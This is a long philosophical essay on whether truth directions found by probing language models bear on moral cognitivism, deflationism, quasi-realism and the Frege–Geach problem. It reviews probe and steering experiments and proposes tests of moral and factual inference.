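How much a model gains by tracking correctness follows from a short calculation. Suppose that it has memorised the correct attributes and that there are n attributes in all, where n is large. If it ignores whether the opening pair was correct, it does best to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and to spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all n. If it keeps track, it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 after a correct pair, and give every attribute 1/n after a random one. The training penalty is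 the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Keeping track therefore saves −log ρ on correct texts and −log(1 − ρ) on random ones, for an average saving of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is a full bit when half the texts are correct, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are.

Even that small benefit was enough for a one-layer model to develop a direction that separated correct texts from random ones. With 99 percent of texts correct and 512 subjects to learn, the model memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches, but the direction appeared much later, and quite suddenly, after around 7,500. When every text was correct, a fully trainable model developed no such direction, presumably because it would not have improved the model's predictions.

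The small model computes the direction by, in effect, comparing a subject's usual attribute with the one that actually appears. During training, the numbers that represent a subject and those that represent its usual attribute become roughly opposite, so they nearly cancel when the model averages them. A subject with the wrong attribute leaves a larger remainder. The model then rescales the result to a standard length, which makes correct and incorrect pairs linearly separable and makes the model's next prediction more confident after a correct pair.

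Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for signs of the same process in ordinary models. In Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a factual statement was less than a quarter as probable after two false sentences as after two true ones. Shifting the activations from false towards true raised that probability, even after false sentences. This is better evidence that a model uses its truth direction than Ying and colleagues obtained for their broad direction, but this direction came from a single kind of fact, the languages that people speak. The developers of Pythia-6.9B released copies saved at many points in training. Across these copies, a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true improved gradually, from an AUROC of 0.59 at step 3,000 to 0.83 at the end. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that rescaling produced the direction in Pythia, so larger models may develop it in another way.

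Their evidence that real text has the required pattern is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. But the labels apply to events, not assertions, so an article that correctly reports that a ceasefire did not happen contains a "false" event and a true sentence. The figures therefore show that denials cluster within articles, which is not quite the same as showing that errors do.

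The most useful result for moral sentences is that the mechanism requires very little. In the artificial language, a "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a given subject. "Wrong" usually completes "Lying to the jury is" too, and "fine" would clash with the model's prediction much as "Rome" would after "The capital of France is". The clash would be the same whether "wrong" names a property or expresses disapproval. Contested moral sentences have no single usual completion, so on this account the model would have to rely on clues about who is writing.

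Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this on moral sentences, however. When they trained small models on natural language, they used one kind of fact at a time and left it to later work whether the directions for different kinds would coincide. They showed that predicting text can produce a truth direction, but not that moral and geographical claims would share one.

Extending their calculation shows when sharing would help a model. Suppose that half of all documents are reliable about facts and half are reliable about morality, judged by what most other text says. If 80 percent of documents are either reliable about both or unreliable about both, then learning that a document is reliable about facts reduces the uncertainty about its moral claims from 1 bit to 0.72. A model would benefit from using one estimate to inform the other. If the two kinds of reliability are unrelated, this benefit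 disappears and the model could just as well track them separately. It might still share a mechanism for the reason given in the derivation, which is that people use the same words to agree and disagree on both subjects. The transfer that Ying and colleagues found would fit either explanation, but it can't independently support the bridge because it is the result that the bridge is supposed to predict.

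### What the schema does not predict

The schema links the truth of a moral sentence to the acceptance of that sentence. It has no instance that links truth to goodness. "The claim that the witness lied is true if and only if the witness lied" holds however bad lying is, and since bad things happen, plenty of true sentences describe them. If we try a probe trained on cities on other pairs of sentences, the derivation therefore gives different predictions for pairs that may look alike:

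| Pair of sentences | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "Lying to the jury is wrong" / "Lying to the jury is fine" | Higher score for the verdict the model accepts |
| "The plague killed millions" / "The plague killed nobody" | Higher score for the unpleasant truth |
| "I told the jury the truth" / "I lied to the jury" | No consistent difference |
| "Don't lie to the jury!" / "Lie to the jury!" | No consistent difference |

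The pair of confessions matters most for the existing evidence. Each is true of some speakers and false of others, so a model with no information about the speaker has no basis for accepting one over the other. If the labels in Ying and colleagues' ethical data turn out to follow the acts instead of the verdicts, the schema does not predict their result, and a noncognitivist cannot explain it by appealing to thin truth. The same applies to Cho and colleagues' finding that the morality of an act affects a model's judgment of grammar. Those results need an explanation in terms of valence, whichever theory of truth is right.

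Another check is to run the probe on commands. "Don't lie to the jury!" conveys much the same disapproval as "Lying to the jury is wrong", but nobody calls a command true, and the schema has no instance for it. If the probe still scored "Don't lie to the jury!" much higher than "Lie to the jury!", the overlap would seem to come from something other than the grammar of assertion, perhaps from approval itself. A small difference would be weaker evidence of this, because people also answer commands with words such as "right" and "no".

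### Whether a real truth direction would refute deflationism

One might object that experiments have already undermined deflationism. Deflationists deny that true sentences share any substantial property, but Marks and Tegmark's truth direction looks like such a property, since it carried over between unrelated subjects and could be used to change a model's answers.

But the sentences may be alike in that the model accepts them, which is consistent with deflationism. Acceptance is a state of a speaker or a system, and it can have a physical basis and physical effects. The claims about Caracas and the earth's orbit may have nothing in common that makes them both true, while a model's acceptance of one has much in common with its acceptance of the other. In the artificial language example, a model trained on texts that consistently paired France with Rome would develop a direction that marked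 "Rome" as correct. Lu and colleagues' opinion axis also suggests that the shared feature is acceptance, since in most models it tracked the model's own answers better than it tracked the truth.

The word "true" still seems to help explain success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who wants to get to a party and believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. It seems that she gets there because her belief is true. A deflationist can give the same explanation without the word "true" by saying that Mary gets there because she believes that the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue, and it is. Likewise, a model gives a correct answer because it accepts that Paris is in France, and Paris is in France. The claim that models succeed when what they accept is true sums up a long list of such cases.

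Nic Damnjanovic has argued that this reply proves too little. Metals conduct electricity, and we take that generalisation to show that being a metal has causal significance. If people with true beliefs tend to get what they want, truth would seem to have causal significance too. Deflationists can answer that the generalisation about metals rests on a common mechanism, whereas the one about belief groups unrelated cases, such as beliefs about parties and capitals. Or they can grant that truth has causal significance in some sense and still deny that it has an underlying nature. The dispute is unresolved, but it concerns the relation between a belief and the world, which a probe that reads only the model's activations cannot detect.

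Another challenge comes from Wright (1995), who argues in *Truth in Ethics* that truth is a standard for assertion distinct from warrant (justification by the evidence), and that meeting this standard is a substantial property of a statement. A juror with no evidence either way has no warrant for "He is guilty" and none for "He is not guilty". But it follows from the schema alone that if "He is guilty" is not true, then "He is not guilty" is true, so truth and warrant behave differently under negation. Horwich and Hartry Field, another deflationist, accept this difference but deny that meeting the standard is a substantial property. They think the standard merely collects cases, such as that it is a mistake to assert that snow is green if snow is not green, and that the word "true" lets us state them all at once.

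Wright's point about negation also suggests a way to tell whether a direction represents truth or acceptance. If it represented truth, exactly one of "He is guilty" and "He is not guilty" would lie on the true side, even for a defendant about whom the model has no information. Both could lie near the middle or on the opposite side if the direction represents acceptance. A physical system could probably pass the test for truth only by luck, because its activations can depend only on information it has received.

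### Whether thin truth makes moral sentences truth-apt

Deflationism might also damage noncognitivism by a route that needs no experiments. If the schema covers "Lying to the jury is wrong", then the sentence can be true, which emotivists denied. Their view that it is neither true nor false leads to a contradiction:

- The sentence is not true. So, by the schema, lying to the jury is not wrong.
- The sentence is not false. But a sentence is false if and only if its negation holds, so it is not the case that lying to the jury is not wrong.

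An emotivist therefore has to keep moral sentences out of the schema or give up the claim that they lack a truth value.

Ayer is the obvious target, since he combined emotivism with a redundancy theory of truth. In 1990 Paul Boghossian argued that these two views are in tension, because separating moral sentences from factual ones requires a stronger notion of truth, on which a sentence can be meaningful and declarative without being true or false. *Minimalism and Expressivism* recounts this argument but finds Ayer consistent. Ayer applied "true" only to propositions and thought that a sentence expresses a proposition only if experience could verify it. He thought moral sentences could not be verified this way, so the schema never applied to them. This defence of Ayer depends on a theory of meaning that deflationists today need not accept.

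Wright offers a more generous test of whether sentences are truth-apt, that is, able to be true or false. It has two parts, syntax and discipline. The sentences must work under negation, after "if" and after "she believes that", and there must be acknowledged standards for when a speaker is entitled to use them. "If lying to the jury is wrong, so is paying someone else to do it" makes perfect sense, and we criticise people whose moral verdicts are inconsistent or ignore relevant facts. Moral sentences pass easily. Wright concludes that there is no room left for the expressivist view that they only look truth-apt. (Wright calls this position minimalism too, but unlike Horwich takes truth to be a substantial property, and one that may consist in different things in ethics and in physics.)

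Critics replied that the test leaves out belief, since it seems a commonplace that a sincere assertion expresses one. If Hume's argument from motivation is sound, moral verdicts do not express beliefs, and so are not real assertions, however well they fit the grammar. In a 1994 exchange in the journal *Analysis*, John Divers and Alexander Miller argued from the grammar and discipline of moral sentences that they are truth-apt, and inferred that they express beliefs. Michael Smith objected that belief has a nature of its own. In *Minimalism, Truth-Aptitude, and Belief* (1994) and an earlier paper in the same exchange, he argued that we have to establish that a state plays the part of a belief before we can call the sentence that expresses it truth-apt.

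In *Minimalism and truth aptness* (1994), Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Smith generalised the point. They take no position on whether truth is thin, but argue that truth-aptness is not. A deflationist about truth can agree. The schema specifies what follows once a sentence is able to be true, but we may need another theory to identify which sentences are. Deflationism about truth is compatible with a more substantial account of truth-aptness because, as Oppy points out in *Minimalism, Fiction and Ethical Truth*, one can give a minimalist account of some semantic words without giving one of them all. This also explains why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes noncognitivists as denying only that moral sentences have "substantial" truth conditions. Noncognitivists can still call moral sentences true in a thin sense.

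*Comrades against Quietism* (Wright 1998) replies by loosening the tie between assertion and belief. Philosophers still argue about whether beliefs can motivate and whether moral judgments do so by themselves, so it can't be a commonplace that every assertion expresses a belief in Hume's sense. Wright suggests that the commonplace is instead that an assertion expresses a commitment, which a speaker can argue for, reason from, doubt or give up. Some commitments may not be beliefs in Hume's sense, although Wright adds that ordinary speakers are happy to call them all "beliefs". This reply preserves the truth-aptness of moral sentences but concedes that truth-aptness doesn't establish that they express beliefs in Hume's sense.

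Commitment in this sense is close to what a truth direction seems to mark, which is a model's acceptance of a sentence on any subject. The overlap therefore matters less to the argument than one might expect. If Wright's test is right, we can find out whether a model's moral sentences are truth-apt from its writing alone. If Jackson, Oppy and Smith are right, we need to know whether the state behind those sentences works as a belief or as a motive, and a direction that marks acceptance in both cases cannot show which. An expressivist can then accept the schema, call moral sentences true and still deny that they express beliefs, but must explain why we put attitudes into declarative sentences.

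## Deriving what quasi-realism predicts

We can voice disapproval without a declarative sentence, by booing or by saying "Don't!" But we can't put a boo after "if" or say that Jon doubts a boo. We can do both with moral sentences, and expressivists have to explain how, if those sentences only express attitudes. Their explanations bear on what to expect from a language model, because they are meant to account for the same patterns of use that the model learned from.

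### The little brother argument

Ayer's emotivism had two attractions. It needed no moral properties beyond the reach of science, and it explained why people who call an act wrong are usually moved to avoid it. It ran into trouble in the 1960s, when Peter Geach and John Searle independently asked what happens to a moral sentence inside a longer one. Geach's example was this argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
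2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Ayer can treat the first line as a cry of disapproval. But a person can sincerely assert the second line while thinking that lying is fine, so "lying is wrong" expresses no disapproval there. If the words mean something different in each line, the argument is invalid, like "Her coat is light, and if her coat is light she will be cold, so she will be cold", where the first "light" refers to colour and the second to weight. Yet the argument about lying is plainly valid. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, because Geach credited Gottlob Frege with the point that a sentence keeps its meaning whether or not anyone is asserting it.

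Calling the premises true in a thin sense doesn't help, because one can state the whole problem without the words "true" and "false", as Schroeder (2008) points out in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*. The problem also extends well beyond logic. "Max hopes that this is good" works just like "Max hopes that this is green", and "good" and "green" also behave alike in questions, in different tenses and with words such as "very". For Schroeder, the problem is that moral and descriptive words behave alike in every construction, although noncognitivists say they have different kinds of meaning.

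R. M. Hare gave the reply that later noncognitivists built on. "This is not green" has different truth conditions from "This is green", but nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning, because "not" turns one set of conditions into the other in a regular way. A noncognitivist can likewise say that "not" turns commending something into some other speech act. The theory still has to be worked out, though. As Schroeder remarks, a rule on which "not" turned every speech act into a promise to get married before July would also be regular. Expressivists need rules that explain why a sentence contradicts its negation and why the argument about the little brother is valid.

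### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

In 1984, Blackburn proposed that a moral conditional expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. To accept the second premise is to disapprove of a state of mind in which you disapprove of lying but not of getting your little brother to lie. Someone who accepts both premises but not the conclusion is in the state they disapprove of. Blackburn called this a "fractured sensibility". The person can resolve it by accepting the conclusion or giving up a premise, which are roughly the options anyone has when faced with a valid argument.

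Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this makes too many arguments valid. Suppose we replace the second premise with "It is wrong to disapprove of lying without disapproving of getting your little brother to lie". On Blackburn's account, the new premise expresses exactly the same attitude as the conditional it replaces, so the new argument should be valid too, but it isn't. Someone could think this combination of attitudes is bad, perhaps because it sets a poor example, without being logically committed to thinking that getting your brother to lie is wrong. The clash Blackburn found is like that of someone who thinks murder is wrong and commits murder anyway, whereas validity requires the kind of clash that exists between believing something and believing its negation.

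### Gibbard's plans

Gibbard looked for the sharper clash in planning. Schroeter and Schroeter's *Is Gibbard a Realist?* gives the example of a man who decides to court a woman, which commits him not to intend anything inconsistent with courting her. Plans can therefore conflict much as beliefs do, and Gibbard used this to build a logic of plans that mirrors the logic of belief.

The construction imagines people who have made up their minds about everything. We can represent a moral judgment by the set of complete plans that are consistent with it, and "not" by switching to all the plans outside that set. For the little brother argument we need only four:

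| Plan | "Lying is wrong" | "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" | "Getting your little brother to lie is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out both acts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Rule out only lying | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Rule out only getting your brother to lie | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Rule out neither | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

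The first premise leaves the plans in the top two rows. The conditional excludes only the plan that rules out lying and allows getting your brother to lie. Together the premises leave only the plan that rules out both acts, so the conclusion holds in every plan that fits them. A person could accept the conditional without disapproving of anything, since it also fits the plan that rules out neither act.

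To cover facts as well, Gibbard paired each complete plan with a complete way the world might be. Take the argument "Lying is wrong; the clerk lied; so the clerk did something wrong". The clerk either lied or did not, and a plan either rules out lying or allows it, which makes four pairs. The moral premise leaves the two pairs whose plan rules out lying, and the factual premise leaves the two in which the clerk lied. In the only pair that fits both premises, the clerk has done something the plan rules out. The same operation, keeping the pairs that fit, handles both the moral premise and the factual one.

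The example about lying needs a repair that Gibbard did not supply. Gibbard's imaginary planners are never indifferent, so any planner who doesn't rule out lying has ruled out *not* lying. "Lying is not wrong" would then fit the same plans as "Not lying is wrong", although the first means that we may lie and the second that we must. James Dreier proposed allowing planners to be indifferent, which means they have decided that it doesn't matter which option they take. The bottom row of the table depends on this repair. Schroeder (2008) says in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation* that Gibbard could not easily accept it, because another of Gibbard's main arguments requires planners who are never indifferent.

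### Negation and "being for"

Schroeder's main objection would remain even with indifferent planners. Gibbard's rule tells us that "Lying is not wrong" expresses whatever state of mind conflicts with thinking that lying is wrong. It does not tell us what that state is or why the conflict exists. Nicholas Unwin had shown why this is hard to do. There are three places to put "not" in "Jon thinks that lying is wrong", but only two in "Jon disapproves of lying":

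| What we say about Jon | In terms of disapproval | In terms of being for |
|---|---|---|
| Jon does not think that lying is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of lying | Jon is not for blaming for lying |
| Jon thinks that lying is not wrong | ? | Jon is for not blaming for lying |
| Jon thinks that not lying is wrong | Jon disapproves of not lying | Jon is for blaming for not lying |

Schroeder proves that the missing entry cannot be disapproval of something else. To conflict with "Lying is wrong" in the way that beliefs conflict, "Lying is not wrong" would have to express disapproval of something incompatible with lying. Likewise, "Not lying is not wrong" would have to express disapproval of something incompatible with not lying. The first thing rules out lying and the second rules out not lying, so they are incompatible with each other, and disapproving of one would conflict with disapproving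 of the other. But the two sentences do not conflict, since anyone who thinks that a white lie is optional accepts both.

Most expressivists have therefore filled the gap with a second attitude, tolerance, and assumed that it conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder objects that this assumes what they need to explain. They also have to add more attitudes for "and", "or" and every combination of them, which leaves endless attitudes whose conflicts nobody has explained.

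Schroeder starts by asking why "Grass is green" has no such problem. Believing that grass is green has two parts, belief and the property of being green, and the "not" in "Jon thinks that grass is not green" goes between them. If it were instead a single attitude towards grass, believing-green, with no parts, there would be nowhere to put the "not". So Schroeder divides disapproval in the same way, into a general favourable attitude called being for and something that it favours, such as blaming people for lying. The right-hand column of the table then has room for all three negations.

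This makes the little brother argument straightforward. Let A stand for blaming for lying and B for blaming for getting your brother to lie. The first premise expresses being for A. The second, read as "either lying is not wrong or getting your brother to lie is wrong", expresses being for (not-A or B). Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion is for A, for (not-A or B) and for not-B. By ordinary logic, nobody could carry out all three. The only special assumption is that being for inconsistent things is itself inconsistent. Belief and intention work this way, but wondering does not, because one can wonder whether it is snowing and also whether it is not.

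The solution covers a language containing only moral sentences. But "or" also joins "Stealing is wrong" to "Grass is green". Schroeder also argues that even the most promising version breaks down over tense and some other constructions. One way to cover mixed sentences is to treat ordinary beliefs as states of being for too, so that believing that grass is green is being for proceeding as if it is. *Against Being For* (2022) argues that this theory does not achieve its aims. In *Expressing Moral Belief*, Hengst (2022) keeps the idea that moral and non-moral sentences express states with the same structure, and treats a moral belief as a disposition to be in a desire-like state.

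These systems converge, and that matters more for studying language models than which of them is right. Each expressivist who improves the logic makes moral acceptance more like factual acceptance. On Gibbard's account, both consist in ruling out pairs of a world and a plan. If ordinary belief is also a state of being for, the two are even more alike. A probe that found a form of acceptance common to moral and factual claims would find what these expressivists have been trying to build.

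### Truth, belief and the possibility of error

Quasi-realists want to recover more than logic. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, contrasts their order of explanation with that of realists. Realists start with moral facts and explain moral judgment as representing them, whereas quasi-realists start with the practical role of moral judgment and try to earn the right to say what realists say. They get moral truth from the truth schema, and moral belief from moral truth, since to believe something is to take it to be true.

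Independence from our attitudes looks harder for a quasi-realist to explain, but Blackburn treats it as a moral question. A realist may read "Lying to a jury would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" as a claim about what moral facts depend on, while a quasi-realist reads it as an ordinary moral judgment against lying to juries in various imagined situations, including one where everyone approves of it.

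Hengst objects to inferring moral belief from moral truth in this way. Like Smith, Hengst thinks expressivists must first show that moral attitudes deserve to count as beliefs. If they are right, a probe that marks moral sentences as true cannot establish that moral attitudes are beliefs.

People also say "I believe that eating meat is wrong, but I might be mistaken". A quasi-realist has to explain what a mistake would be if there is no fact to get wrong. Blackburn starts from the qualities we admire in a judge of moral questions, such as being informed, sensitive, mature, imaginative and coherent. We know that other people's opinions suffer from a lack of these qualities, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt ourselves. On his account, when I worry that I am mistaken, I am worrying that I would change my mind if I improved in these ways.

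Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this works for ordinary mistakes but not for fundamental ones. Egan calls a belief stable if the person who holds it would keep it through any change they would count as an improvement. Suppose my belief that eating meat is acceptable is stable. On Blackburn's account, to worry that it is mistaken is to worry that some improvement would make me give it up, but if the belief is stable, no improvement would. So I cannot coherently regard it as both stable and possibly wrong. I can still regard your stable beliefs as wrong, because I need not share your idea of an improvement. The theory therefore seems to guarantee me against fundamental error in a way it guarantees nobody else, and everyone else who accepts the theory can claim the same for themselves.

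Blackburn replied that Egan had failed to distinguish changes that really are improvements from changes that the believer would regard as improvements. A belief that survives every change the believer would regard as an improvement might not survive every real improvement, so a stable belief can still be mistaken. Ridge accepts the distinction but thinks the main task is to say exactly what state of mind "I might be mistaken" expresses, which Blackburn never does. Ridge's own account begins with "might", which concerns roughly what acceptable standards of evidence would permit us to believe. Ridge then argues that Egan switches between "could" and "would" in his challenge. This seems right as far as it goes, since I can be confident that no improvement would change my mind and still allow that one could.

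This dispute is about whether expressivists can make sense of a kind of remark that people plainly make. A model trained on people's writing will learn to make such remarks too, whichever side is right. We can usefully test whether the remark accompanies a lower degree of acceptance inside the model, as a similar remark about a date or a distance should.

### Whether quasi-realism is make-believe

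The more a quasi-realist agrees with the realist, the less sincere the agreement seems. David Lewis claimed in 2005 that quasi-realism is a kind of fictionalism, on which people say things they don't strictly believe, as they might say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. Blackburn rejected this, replying that a quasi-realist who says that eating people is wrong is expressing a real attitude, not pretending to believe in a special fact.

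In the 2025 blog post *Lewis on Quasi-Realism*, Schwarz argues that Lewis had a different sort of sentence in mind. Quasi-realists want to say that eating people has the property of being wrong, that its wrongness does not depend on us, that we can recognise this, and that anyone who recognises it will oppose eating people. These statements seem to entail that we can detect some properties, and that detecting them inevitably makes us favour or oppose things. This is the realist's theory of moral psychology rather than an ordinary moral remark, and quasi-realists became quasi-realists largely because they think that theory is false. If they assert it anyway, to match everything the realist says, they must do so without believing it.

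Quasi-realists could refuse to say it. A commenter on the post defends this option, arguing that Blackburn wanted to vindicate moral practice, not philosophical theories about it, and that his logic might block the inference. Schwarz answers that quasi-realists aim to explain our practice as it is, including which inferences strike us as valid. Refusing would save them from fictionalism, but they would no longer match all the realist's claims. In either case, the charge of fictionalism does not affect verdicts such as "Lying to the jury is wrong", which are the sentences researchers have given to models.

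Make-believe might not show up in a probe anyway. Ying and colleagues' truth probes transferred well between empirical and fictional statements. Perhaps the model represents the fictional ones as reports of what happens in a story, which would make its acceptance of them ordinary belief. But the result gives no reason to expect a truth direction to separate sentences a speaker believes from sentences a speaker accepts within a pretence.

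### Moral attitudes made from the parts of belief

A noncognitivist can explain moral talk without vindicating it. In *The Unity of Moral Attitudes*, Shiller aims only to say what moral attitudes are and how we could come to have them. The account starts from the view that believing something involves a structured mental representation built from concepts. On this account, two concepts can combine because of their form, not their meaning, just as a LEGO head fits onto a LEGO torso because of its shape, not because it represents a head.

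It follows that a mind could assemble structures that don't represent anything. Shiller compares them to the opening of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which has English grammar although many of its words have no established meaning. A moral judgment contains a concept like *wrong*, whose function is to influence action rather than to represent a property. But *wrong* combines with other concepts in the same ways as *green*, so we can negate it, quantify over it, and hope or wonder whether it applies.

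These longer combinations may have no purpose of their own. Shiller compares them to daydreams. A daydream about a horse has no particular effect on how we deal with horses, but it is about a horse because it uses the concept we use when we see one. Similarly, "Lying is not wrong" expresses a negative moral attitude because it contains the concept of negation, whose proper function is in factual thought. Shiller calls this a recipe semantics because it identifies an attitude by its ingredients.

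Shiller also speculates about how noncognitive attitudes came to have the structure of beliefs. In this account, our ancestors first had ordinary beliefs about which acts their group allowed. Over many generations, these states came to motivate people to follow the rules, and then to influence what the rules were, until they no longer served to represent anything. The old grammar stayed because it did little harm. Shiller admits that many of the details may be false, and uses the account mainly to show that the shared structure would not be a strange coincidence.

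If moral attitudes use the same mechanisms as beliefs, we should expect the two to overlap in the brain. A similar argument can be made for language models, but it needs another step. "Not", "if" and "thinks that" appear in text on every subject, and a model could reuse what it has learned about them in moral sentences. If so, even finding that one mechanism handles negation in both "Grass is not green" and "Lying is not wrong" would not show that both sentences express representations of the world.

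The recipe account does differ from quasi-realism in how much incoherence it allows. Quasi-realists want moral reasoning to be as coherent as factual reasoning, and count it as a failure if their theory cannot deliver this. On Shiller's account, unusual combinations may not do anything sensible. In a commentary on Shiller's paper, Derek Baker reads the account as allowing that some complex moral sentences mean nothing. A model that handled simple moral verdicts well but became erratic with elaborate ones would be a bigger problem for quasi-realism than for Shiller's account.

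### The predictions for a model

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ways in which moral and factual claims behave alike, including negation, inference, questions, translation and reports of what people believe. We can turn several of these into tests of a model:

| Feature | Moral and factual examples | What the model should do in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Lying is not wrong" / "Grass is not green" | Accept a sentence less when it accepts the negation more |
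| Conditionals | "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" / "If it is snowing, the children will want to play outside" | Accept the whole without having to accept the part after "if" |
| Inference | The little brother argument / the same argument about snow | Accept the conclusion more after reading the premises |
| Confidence | "Eating meat is probably wrong" / "The train is probably late" | Assign degrees of confidence that fit together |
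| Belief reports | "Jon thinks that lying is not wrong" / "Jon thinks that grass is not green" | Distinguish Jon's view from having no view, and from its own |

Gibbard's plans make the prediction about confidence more precise. Suppose that we give each plan a weight according to how inclined someone is to adopt it: 0.5 for ruling out both acts, 0.2 for ruling out only lying, 0.1 for ruling out only getting the brother to lie, and 0.2 for ruling out neither. The person's confidence in a sentence is the total weight of the plans that fit it. This gives 0.7 for "Lying is wrong", 0.8 for the conditional and 0.6 for the conclusion. Whatever the weights, the conclusion can fail only where at least one premise fails, so

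confidence in conclusion ≥ confidence in premise 1 + confidence in premise 2 − 1

Here the lower limit is 0.5. The same inequality holds for factual arguments, with possible worlds in place of plans. The inequality would be easy to check by asking a model for its confidence in many such triples, in several wordings, as Smolin and Wilder did with factual questions. The test should distinguish confidence from strength of disapproval, since one can be almost certain that a white lie is slightly wrong and only half sure that eating meat is gravely wrong.

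Expressivist theory is weakest on belief reports. Schroeder wrote in 2008 that noncognitivists had made very little progress with verbs such as "hopes" and "wonders". But the prediction doesn't require a finished theory, because it rests on how people use these words. A model should distinguish all three of Unwin's sentences about Jon simply because writers do. Its success would therefore show that it has learned the patterns that every theory of moral language has to explain, not that expressivists have solved the Frege–Geach problem.

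As with the truth schema, these shared patterns of use predict a shared mechanism only if we also assume that a network will use one mechanism where one is enough.

### Testing inference with a truth probe

Researchers can use a probe to look for inference inside the model as well as in its answers. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how premises change a probe's output for a later sentence. In one dataset, the model read that a picture shows four children playing in some water, and then that the children are wet. The other used school science questions, with premises such as the fact that New York is in the northern hemisphere. For each item, they compared the probe's output with and without the premises, and also tried unrelated premises and strings of random characters.

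The premises had a large effect. On the science questions, one kind of probe, trained on examples without premises and applied to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, gave conclusions presented alone an average probability of 0.50. This rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the conclusion and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. Training the probe on examples with premises moved those two averages to 0.92 and 0.10.

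However, irrelevant text also moved the probes. In probes trained without premises, an unrelated or scrambled premise often shifted the output about as much as the real one did. In the better probes trained with premises, the irrelevant shift was roughly half the size of the real one. A moral version of the experiment would therefore have to show that a relevant moral premise moves the probe more than irrelevant text does.

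Schouten and colleagues also shifted the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for an affirmed premise towards "false", without changing the premise's wording. Conclusions that the premise supported became less probable, and those it contradicted became more probable. The largest change was about ten percentage points. The truth direction therefore helps carry information from premise to conclusion, at least for these questions.

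Neither dataset contains moral premises, so the experiment leaves open whether a moral argument would move the probe in the same way. The little brother argument itself would make a poor test item, because a model probably accepts its conclusion already. Sentences about unspecified acts avoid this problem, and they also remove the valence of the act. The hypothesis in each row below is "What Ben did was wrong":

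| Premises | Expected change in the probe's output |
|---|---|
| What Ana did was wrong. If what Ana did was wrong, what Ben did was wrong. | Clear rise |
| What Ana did was wrong. If what Ben did was wrong, what Ana did was wrong. | Small rise at most |
| What Ana did was not wrong. If what Ben did was wrong, what Ana did was wrong. | Clear fall |

The top two rows contain the same words, with only the names in the conditional swapped, so a probe that reacts only to the word "wrong" would give them the same score. A matching set about whether Ana's and Ben's trains were late would show how large the changes should be. The probe should be trained on plain factual sentences, since the question is whether the same direction works for both moral and factual claims.

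Van Roojen's objection suggests another item, in which "It is wrong to disapprove of what Ana did without disapproving of what Ben did" replaces the conditional in the top row. If the probe's output rose much less, the model would be processing moral conditionals differently from criticisms of combined attitudes, and Blackburn's 1984 proposal would describe that processing poorly. Gibbard's and Schroeder's systems both allow for the difference.

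The most informative step would be to repeat the intervention on a mixed argument. Given "Lying is wrong" and "The clerk lied", a researcher could push either premise towards "false" along the factual truth direction and see whether "The clerk did something wrong" becomes less probable. If both pushes worked, the model would be using one direction to combine a moral premise and a factual premise in an inference. That would be much closer to the "same machinery" of the original inference than transfer between separate lists of sentences is. But Gibbard's pairs of worlds and plans would also lead us to expect this result, so it would fit quasi-realism as well as cognitivism. If only the factual push worked, both views would have to explain why, and the result would fit more easily with Ayer's emotivism, or with Shiller's view that moral attitudes share the form of beliefs but not always their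 function.

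## Finding the difference that remains between the theories

An experiment can favour one theory over another only if the two disagree about something it could detect. But expressivists have gradually accepted most of the claims that used to distinguish their opponents' views from their own. In 2004 James Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism and asked what the two sides still disagree about.

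### How the old contrasts disappeared

Early expressivists denied a series of things that realists affirmed. For each denial there is now a schema, modelled on the truth schema, that lets an expressivist withdraw it:

| Notion | Schema | What expressivists used to say |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "Lying is wrong" is true if and only if lying is wrong | No moral sentence is true |
| Fact | It is a fact that lying is wrong if and only if lying is wrong | There are no moral facts |
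| Belief | A sentence expresses the belief that lying is wrong if and only if it means that lying is wrong | Moral sentences do not express beliefs |
| Representation | A sentence represents lying as wrong if and only if it means that lying is wrong | Moral sentences do not represent anything |

An expressivist who thinks that lying is wrong can use the first two schemas to conclude that "Lying is wrong" is true and states a fact. The other two schemas apply to any sentence with the right meaning, whether or not one accepts it, so even someone who thinks that lying is fine should agree that "Lying is wrong" expresses a belief.

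It is hard to accept some of the schemas and reject the rest. An expressivist who grants moral truth will find it hard to deny moral facts, because "It is a fact that lying is wrong" seems to add nothing to "It is true that lying is wrong". The quasi-realist then moves from moral truth to moral belief. Simpson (2020) recounts in *Creeping Minimalism and Subject Matter* that Blackburn resisted a minimalist reading of representation for a time, but later accepted that too.

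On a minimalist reading, the schemas also have an order of explanation. "Lying is wrong" represents lying as wrong *because* it means that lying is wrong. Representation therefore can't explain why the sentence means what it does, just as being a bachelor can't explain why a man is unmarried.

*Solving the problem of creeping minimalism* (Simpson, 2017) gives an example of how far the agreement now goes. In 1988, Richard Boyd defined moral realism by three theses: moral statements are true or false, their truth is largely independent of our opinions, and ordinary moral reasoning is often a reliable way to find out which are true. Blackburn responded in 2015, "I agree to all these claims".

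So if "belief" has its thin sense, the inference from language models leads to a conclusion that expressivists already accept. They can conclude that moral judgments are beliefs without probing a model, because this follows from the schema for belief once we know what moral sentences mean. The inference counts against expressivism only if "belief" has a thicker sense, which defenders of the inference have to specify.

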